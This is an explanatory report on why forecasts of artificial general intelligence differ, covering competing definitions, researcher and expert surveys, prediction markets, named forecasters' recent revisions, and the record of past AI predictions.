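# Why the pace of AI progress is disputed, and what the dispute means for policy

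## What does "AGI" mean, and how does the definition move the date?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. Some informed people expect it next year, some in the second half of the century, and some never, while a few think it is already here. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, suggested that AGI had arrived or become imminent with the release of its model Astra. Musser, reporting the claim for Scientific American in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, noted that AI met some older definitions several years ago but still lacks faculties that others treat as essential. The disagreement over dates is therefore partly about wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, two nearly equivalent questions produced answers 69 years apart.

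### Basic terms

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. A training program compares this prediction with what actually came next, adjusts the values to make the correct answer more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers then train the network further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Predicting text well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, which is why training on this one narrow task produces a system with so many uses.

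Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run an AI system, and scaling means improving models by using more compute, more data and larger networks. Forecasters care about both because the gains from scaling have followed fairly regular curves. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count compute trends among the few inputs to AGI forecasts that have real predictive value.

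An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Useful timelines give probabilities by year. A forecaster's median is the year by which she gives the milestone a 50% chance, though people also use "median" for the middle answer in a group. Her 25% year is the earlier year by which she gives it a 25% chance, and it is more useful to a government preparing for an early arrival.

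Both uses appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports a survey from April and May 2026. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median expert put the chance that AGI arrives before 2100 at 80%. Someone who holds both views gives AGI by 2050 a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) and reaches even odds between 2050 and 2065.

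### Four definitions and one imagined system

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first LLMs were barely articulate but general, so if generality is enough, AGI arrived with them. Most forecasters also require a certain level of skill, and they often add a condition about price or a physical body.

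Under its charter, OpenAI counts systems as AGI if they are highly autonomous and "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but the charter does not specify which work counts or how to measure "most". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans". *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), restates the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term.

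Surveys of researchers tend to use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

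The forecasting website Metaculus needs a question that somebody can eventually mark as resolved, so it uses concrete tests. To count in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a single unified system must meet four conditions, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, sets out in full:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask it as a machine.
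- It assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware.
- It averages at least 90% on a broad question-and-answer benchmark, with no subject below 75%.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on its first answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But a footnote in the same publication sets a higher standard of "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

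Suppose a company sells a system that works entirely through a computer. It beats the 90th-percentile professional on 95% of the tasks in every desk-based occupation, but it costs twice as much as the person it would replace and cannot control a robot.

| Definition | Physical work | Cost limit | Result for the imagined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter | Not stated | None | Arguable: depends on whether manual work counts towards "most", and on how much supervision the system needs |
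| HLMI, in Grace and colleagues | Included in "every task" | Cheaper than people | Fails on cost and on manual tasks |
| Metaculus | Required | None | Fails: no model car |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | Excluded | Five times human cost | Passes |

Whether the panel's test is the easiest depends on the machine being tested. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the Metaculus test too strict because it includes robotics, and too lax because it has no condition about long projects or new scientific ideas. A good chatbot with a capable robot arm might pass the Metaculus test and still be useless for most remote jobs. Because either test can be the harder one, readers can't convert a date under one into a date under the other by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years.

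The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also uses the term HLMI, but defines it as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, excluding manual work. The median forecast was 2030. The forecasters were a different group from the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, so the narrower definition explains only some unknown part of the earlier date.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

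Two people who agree on a definition can also be forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its effects. So a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

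Productivity gains can come long after people first adopt a technology. American factories began using electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Adoption itself can be faster, however, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

The four definitions fall at different points along this path. HLMI depends only on capability. The panel requires a product on the market, which puts its date at the beginning of deployment. Its forecasters predict the year in which most panelists will agree that AGI exists, so the date also includes the time it takes to persuade them. Metaculus counts from the day somebody publicly describes the system, which could be months after engineers had it working. The charter's phrase "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" could describe what a system can do or what it is actually doing in the economy, and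 the dates implied by the two readings may be years apart.

### The 2023 survey: two questions, 69 years

The clearest evidence on the effect of wording comes from the survey that Grace and colleagues ran between 5 and 24 October 2023. They contacted researchers who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues, around 20,000 people according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a note on the method by the survey's leader, Katja Grace. They paid respondents and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions about AI risk. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) took part. The respondents were experts in AI, not in forecasting, and only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI.

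Most questions went to a random part of the sample. The question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) went to 1,714 people. A separate question, which received 774 answers, was about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were again told to consider feasibility, not adoption.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points. Call that curve Fᵢ(t): the probability that respondent i gives to the milestone by year t. They then averaged the curves of all N respondents,

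F(t) = (1/N) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)],

and reported the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. This is the median of an averaged curve, and it need not match the answer of the middle respondent. People who think a milestone very remote pull it back a long way. If 40% of respondents gave almost no chance to a milestone this century, the other 60% would have to average above 83% before the curve reached the halfway mark.

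| Milestone | 10% year (2023 survey) | 50% year (2023 survey) | 50% year (2022 survey) | 50% year (2016 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 | 2061 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 | 2136 |

The dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour are hard to reconcile. As 80,000 Hours puts it, "occupations are just bundles of tasks". If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job, so full automation of labour should come no later than HLMI. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions, so differences of opinion between the groups cannot easily explain the gap. An unusual sample is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022 as well.

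Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the answers differ, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so people who fear a war or a collapse had a reason to give later dates for full automation. Respondents also had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last, before they gave a date for full automation. Thinking about a specific job such as surgery may make full automation seem harder than the abstract phrase "every task" does.

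The preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), adds two possible misreadings. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have estimated when AI would be adopted, despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make the second mistake when they describe the full-automation estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which contradicts the survey's wording. However, language models drafted most of that report, so the mistake is weak evidence about how human respondents read the question. 80,000 Hours suggests that people may have imagined that humans would always do a few jobs, such as the priesthood, but the survey had told them to ignore the advantages of being human in such jobs. None of these explanations has been tested directly.

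A smaller change, in how the question was asked, also had a large effect. Half the respondents estimated the probability of reaching a milestone by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half estimated when the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For the same milestone, HLMI, the first group reached 50% after 34 years and the second after 17, or roughly 2057 and 2040. The published date of 2047 combines the two formats with equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

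Grace and colleagues themselves take such effects as a sign that even the averaged answer to any one question is not an accurate guide. Changes between survey waves are somewhat more trustworthy because the wording stayed almost the same. In the fourteen months before October 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full-automation date moved 48 years earlier. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the full-automation date had moved 28 years later.

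Researchers' forecasts shifted by 13 years in fourteen months, so 2047 is best read as a record of what they thought in the autumn of 2023. Grace ran another wave of the survey in 2024 and said in October 2025 that its results were coming soon, but there were still none on the AI Impacts blog in mid-April 2026.

### Is there a threshold at all?

Some critics think that a better definition would not make AGI a useful concept. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is neither a clear nor an actionable threshold. One reason to doubt its clarity is that AI abilities are uneven, or "jagged". A system may be excellent in one domain and poor in a closely related one, so there is no moment at which it becomes "human-level".

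In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure AGI by scoring models on ten domains taken from a leading theory of human cognition. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with critical weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory. The 57% averages strong abilities with others that are nearly missing, so it does not mean that GPT-5 is a little over halfway to a human mind.

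Gradual improvement, like unevenness, makes it hard to set a clear threshold for AGI. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI performance on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. The study found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow areas. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. This is evidence against the most jagged picture of progress, although the sample left out work that language models cannot attempt, where the largest gaps would be. Steady improvement also makes any date for when AI can do "most work" look arbitrary, because no abrupt change in ability marks the threshold. When success rises by several points a year, the date depends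 on whether the required success rate is 70% or 95%.

Defenders of the concept can answer by defining AGI as expert level or better at every cognitive task. A system then qualifies when its weakest ability reaches that level, so uneven abilities make the date later but not vague. Sarma and colleagues list one such definition, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which must match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The expert panel's test is nearly the same but slightly more lenient about the last tenth of the tasks in each job. Checking every occupation would be laborious, and people would argue about borderline cases, but the question would be whether a system meets a stated condition.

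That answers the objection that AGI is unclear, but not the objection that it is not actionable, because a test that depends on a model's weakest ability is passed late by design. Sarma and colleagues warn that systems well short of general intelligence could pose serious risks in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion. A model could be dangerous in all three areas years before it could do every ordinary desk job on the list.

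## How far apart are the forecasts, and who makes them?

Agreeing on a definition removes only part of the disagreement. In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known forecasters of rapid AI progress, said AI was more likely than not to surpass every human expert before 2029. Half a year earlier, an expert panel's median forecast for AGI, an easier milestone, was 2050, even assuming AGI arrives this century. The two forecasts come from different kinds of people. In the months between the forecasts, AI also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

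### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, people whose predictions were unusually accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. When the panel began in 2025, its experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

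In the first three waves, the four professions, including people in industry, gave much the same forecasts on subjects such as drug discovery and electricity use. Of 408 comparisons between professions, 32 showed a statistically significant difference; chance alone would produce about 20.

The superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts for AGI. Both groups' median chance of AGI before 2100 was 80%. Assuming AGI does arrive by then, the median date was 2047 for the superforecasters and 2050 for the experts. These dates exclude the possibility that AGI comes later or never. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% accounts for that possibility.

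| By the year | Experts' probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Probability with all futures included |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The correction is larger for later dates. With all futures included, the 25% year moves only from 2039 to about 2042, by linear interpolation, and even odds come around 2057. A 75% chance requires a conditional probability of 94%, which comes some time after 2065, perhaps near the end of the century. A government worried about early arrival can therefore use the conditional figures with little error, but anyone who quotes 2050 as the experts' even-odds year is too early by about seven years. These estimates are approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

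The remaining 20% covers the possibilities that AGI arrives after 2100, that it never arrives, and that it arrives but the panel continues to disagree about it.

Panelists also forecast a nearer milestone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes at a stated success rate. When the survey opened, the best model could do software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. All three groups therefore expected the time horizon to roughly double. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR put a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

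The groups agreed much less about when the horizon would reach eight hours. Superforecasters gave a median of 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. Going from three hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings. The public therefore expected one doubling within eight months and then about a decade for the next one and a half, which is hard to reconcile with any smooth trend.

### Metaculus and earlier groups of forecasters

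In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Their median was seventeen years earlier than the panel's conditional median. 80,000 Hours counts nearly 2,000 responses to the Metaculus question, whose criteria involve four tests and a model car.

The different tests must explain some of that, but two earlier groups used the same definition as Metaculus and their forecasts still differed widely. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters with an excellent record and a close interest in AI, gave a similar chance, about 28%, of AGI by 2030.

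ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts explains part of the difference. Selection probably explains another part, since people who choose to forecast AI tend to think it important. 80,000 Hours suspects the same of Metaculus users. Superforecasters without that interest, however, know less about the technology.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to the US public. According to a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults responded. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current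 work by then.

The two groups had similar views of what AI can already do. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and to a similar degree. The groups therefore disagree mostly about how capable AI will become and how much time it will save. Even the public's answers imply unusually fast growth. When the researchers entered each person's beliefs into an economic model, the median American's implied US growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%.

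Experience may explain some of the gap. At Anthropic, 59% of staff say that AI cuts the time they need for a task by at least three quarters, but only 26% of the US adults who use AI in their jobs report such a large saving. However, the staff also chose to join an AI company and have a stake in its success. The survey cannot separate what they have learned at work from what they already believed when they applied.

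### Named forecasters

The heads of the leading companies expect AGI within a few years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI", and wrote in October 2024 that it "could come as early as 2026". Sarma and colleagues report that at Davos in January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. By September 2026 OpenAI was suggesting that AGI had arrived or was imminent.

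Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company Google DeepMind, has repeatedly shortened his estimate of the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI). In August 2025 he said five to ten years, and in early 2026 he said three to five. *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he predicted a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain in two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. Hunt gives no technical reason for the change.

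Company leaders see the next generation of models before anyone else, which gives them an advantage in forecasting. But they also raise money on the promise of AGI, and people who doubt that promise are unlikely to start or run such companies.

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, formerly led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive field. Christiano has in mind systems that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling.

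Patel (2026) shortened his forecast during the autumn. He writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Patel accepts that AI has shown little ability to ask deep new questions. He thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mainly want to know whether a new training method produces a better model, and they can find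 out by trying it.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

On 27 November 2026 Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they disagree mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress keeps accelerating. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Patel gives Erdil's figure as around 20%, while Erdil himself says 10–20% over the next three years.

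Erdil doubts that better software alone can keep such a loop going. If computing hardware were fixed and real-world data roughly fixed, AI systems would have to keep finding ways to use them more efficiently, with improvements of many factors of ten before the gains ran out. Erdil thinks the present evidence does not justify much confidence that this would happen. Kokotajlo considers it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects a large acceleration to follow, and thinks current weaknesses, such as the need for enormous amounts of data, would then disappear fairly quickly.

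Kokotajlo and Erdil's disagreement looks larger in years than in probabilities. Kokotajlo's median forecast is before 2029, while Erdil's, for the somewhat different milestone of full automation, is 2040. Their probabilities for the next three years differ by thirty or forty percentage points. Patel reports that neither considers this difference huge, and that both think either probability is high enough to require a serious plan. Even Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

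### Sceptics, and the dates of the forecasts

The best-known sceptical statements are older. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in October 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and added that it could take much longer. His central estimate was still close to the five to ten years that Hassabis gave the following summer. LeCun thinks LLMs cannot reach that level because they lack a model of the world, sensory contact with it, and the ability to plan. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in 2022 that deep learning, the method behind LLMs, was hitting a wall. Journalists often credit the roboticist Rodney Brooks with the view that AGI is 300 years away, but they usually quote the number without a definition or a probability.

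| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence, if developers do not slow down | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | The same | 10–20% within three years |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
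| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Full cognitive range of the human brain | 2028–2029 |
| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| US adults | August 2026 | The same | 39% expect it by 2030 |
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | Panel's definition of AGI | 50% by 2050, if before 2100 |
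| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 50% by 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | Four tests, including robotics | 50% by 2033 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Nobel-laureate level in several fields | 2027–2028 |
| Altman | January 2025 | AGI | Probably before 2029 |
| LeCun | October 2024 | Human-level AI | Several years to a decade, perhaps much longer |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |

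Everything below Hassabis in the table predates the mathematical results of autumn 2026, as do the statements by Marcus and Brooks, so some of these views may have changed since. Sarma and colleagues note that in a 2025 survey of the expert panel, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. AI solved one the next year. This was a large surprise for the experts who gave 30%, and some of them would presumably now give earlier dates for AGI.

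But the November forecasters are not a representative sample. Christiano, Kokotajlo and Erdil all appeared on a podcast whose host had just become convinced that superintelligence was near. Nobody yet knows how much of the gap between their forecasts and the panel's comes from new evidence and how much from the choice of guests.

### How the dates have moved

Most forecasts of when AGI will arrive moved earlier between 2020 and 2024. The Metaculus median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to 2031 by early 2025. Over the following year, the dates by which Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% and a 50% chance of arriving each moved two years later, leaving both a year further away than before. In 2025, several individuals, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford, also adopted later dates. In the first months of 2026, most of those who published new estimates moved them earlier again.

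Kokotajlo has published the revisions to his forecasts in unusual detail. In April 2025 he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They then moved their estimates later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That pace alone would put the same sequence between late 2027 and mid-2029. They have since raised the figure to about 75%.

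By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought that median forward to mid-2028, partly because new models had kept up the fast trend in time horizons and Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

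The forecast also moved earlier because Kokotajlo changed his judgement of what an automated coder would need. He had assumed a time horizon of three years at 80% success, but lowered this to one year after being impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If the horizon doubles every four months, cutting the requirement to a third saves a little over six months, so on a simple extrapolation this one judgement accounts for about a third of the whole shift.

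In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added a second method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. Their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

A much bigger change came on 10 November. In April Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, had not expected AI to replace even the programmers until mid-2028. Before the November change, he gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately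 slow down.

The revision followed METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, largely because of AI. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The forecasters published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the conclusion. Since the forecast moved this far on an estimate about one company, it could move back if the next estimate is lower.

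Erdil's forecast has also moved earlier. In 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu, who were starting a company together to automate all work, gave Patel an interview whose first section is headed "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil's median forecast for full automation is now 2040, well over a decade earlier than that heading implies.

Changes among the wider panel have been smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. They estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people answered both times, so new panel members cannot explain the rise. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that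 most forecasters underestimated progress in the 18 months to October 2026. Only the company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly.

### Three views behind the dates

Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters by how they think AI progresses. "Scaling maximalists" expect more computing power, together with AI's help in research, to take present methods to AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s. They think new algorithms help, but much less than additional computing power. Sarma and colleagues give Amodei as an example and cite *AI 2027* as the most detailed statement of the view.

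"Paradigm shift advocates" think that AGI will build on deep learning but needs ideas that nobody has yet worked out. Those who think a few targeted innovations will be enough expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, while those who think a more radical departure is needed expect it in the 2050s or later. LeCun and Marcus both belong to this group, with Marcus at the more sceptical end.

"Economic skeptics" may accept an early date for AGI, but they expect regulation, slow-moving organisations, a shortage of robots or public opposition to hold back its effects, and so place an economic transformation in the 2040s or later. A person can therefore agree with the scaling maximalists about the technology and still doubt that the economy will change quickly.

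Kokotajlo and Erdil argued mainly about whether AI research will accelerate itself, a disagreement the labels do not capture. Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of any resulting gains as a separate question, along with whether present methods are sufficient and how fast the economy will change. People who believe AGI will never be built fall outside all three groups.

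## How reliable have past AI forecasts been?

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, because by most definitions AGI has not arrived. But people have been predicting AI's progress since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Some founders of the field expected human-level machines decades too soon. Since 2021, most forecasts of how AI would score on difficult tests a few years later have been too low.

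### Forecasts that were too early

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) dates the line to 1965, while *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) dates it to 1960. The forecast failed whichever date is right, but Simon's view was less extreme than the sentence suggests. He expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work, some problem solving and services that depend on meeting face to face.

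The best-known quotation from Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, is unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation "made up". The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him Ronald. But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, and thirty years later it was not.

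In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an economist's estimate that the number of active US radiologists has since grown by about 10%. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, even though regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology.

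The job figures refute Hinton's conclusion about jobs, but they don't show whether he was right that AI would read scans better than people. Radiologists could keep their jobs even if it did, because they also advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures, and because the US public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in 2025 Hinton said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

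Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three as misses. Of the five forecasts the site has settled, one came true. Five is too few to estimate a success rate, and the site picks the most prominent predictions, not a representative sample. Amodei and Altman may turn out to have been wrong by only a year or two, whereas Simon's deadline passed more than forty years ago.

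### Forecasts that were too late

In 2022, AI researchers surveyed by Katja Grace expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by around 2027. Researchers surveyed a year later said 2025, but 80,000 Hours points out that AI arguably already could in 2023 and certainly could by 2024. One early arrival is weak evidence that the forecasts were biased, because a forecaster who gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2027 also gives it some chance by 2024. Misses in the same direction on many questions are stronger evidence.

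Forecasters in several contests have underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021. Forecasters predicted AI scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. They expected too little progress, and did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023. AI experts expected even less progress than the forecasters did.

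A larger test came from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
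|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are not independent. Still, both groups were clearly surprised, the superforecasters more so. The compute used for training also grew faster than the superforecasters predicted. General caution about technology does not explain these errors, because both groups were far too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

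In spring 2026 the expert panel's forecast of AI time horizons also began to look low. The median expert expected time horizons to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but one new model covered about 84% of that rise in May, while the survey was still open. That model had already exceeded the public's lower forecast. New models arrive irregularly, so one jump does not show how fast time horizons would rise over the rest of the year.

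Forecasts have tended to underestimate AI's test scores, but have often overestimated its effect on jobs and progress toward human-level machines. Developers can aim directly at a published test, but replacing a radiologist also requires changes in hospitals, insurance and law.

### What the sceptics predicted

Many in the field expected slower progress than the early optimists did. In a 1972 poll, 67 British and American computer scientists were asked when machines would reach adult human intelligence. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala, lists 63 answers: 17 people chose ten or twenty years, 20 chose fifty, and 26 chose more than fifty. By most definitions, machines had not reached that level by 2022, so the 26 were right.

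The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the AI methods of the day would not lead to human-like intelligence. Muehlhauser read the original report and judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with 1960s techniques, so readers could easily mistake his criticism of those techniques for a claim about all future computers.

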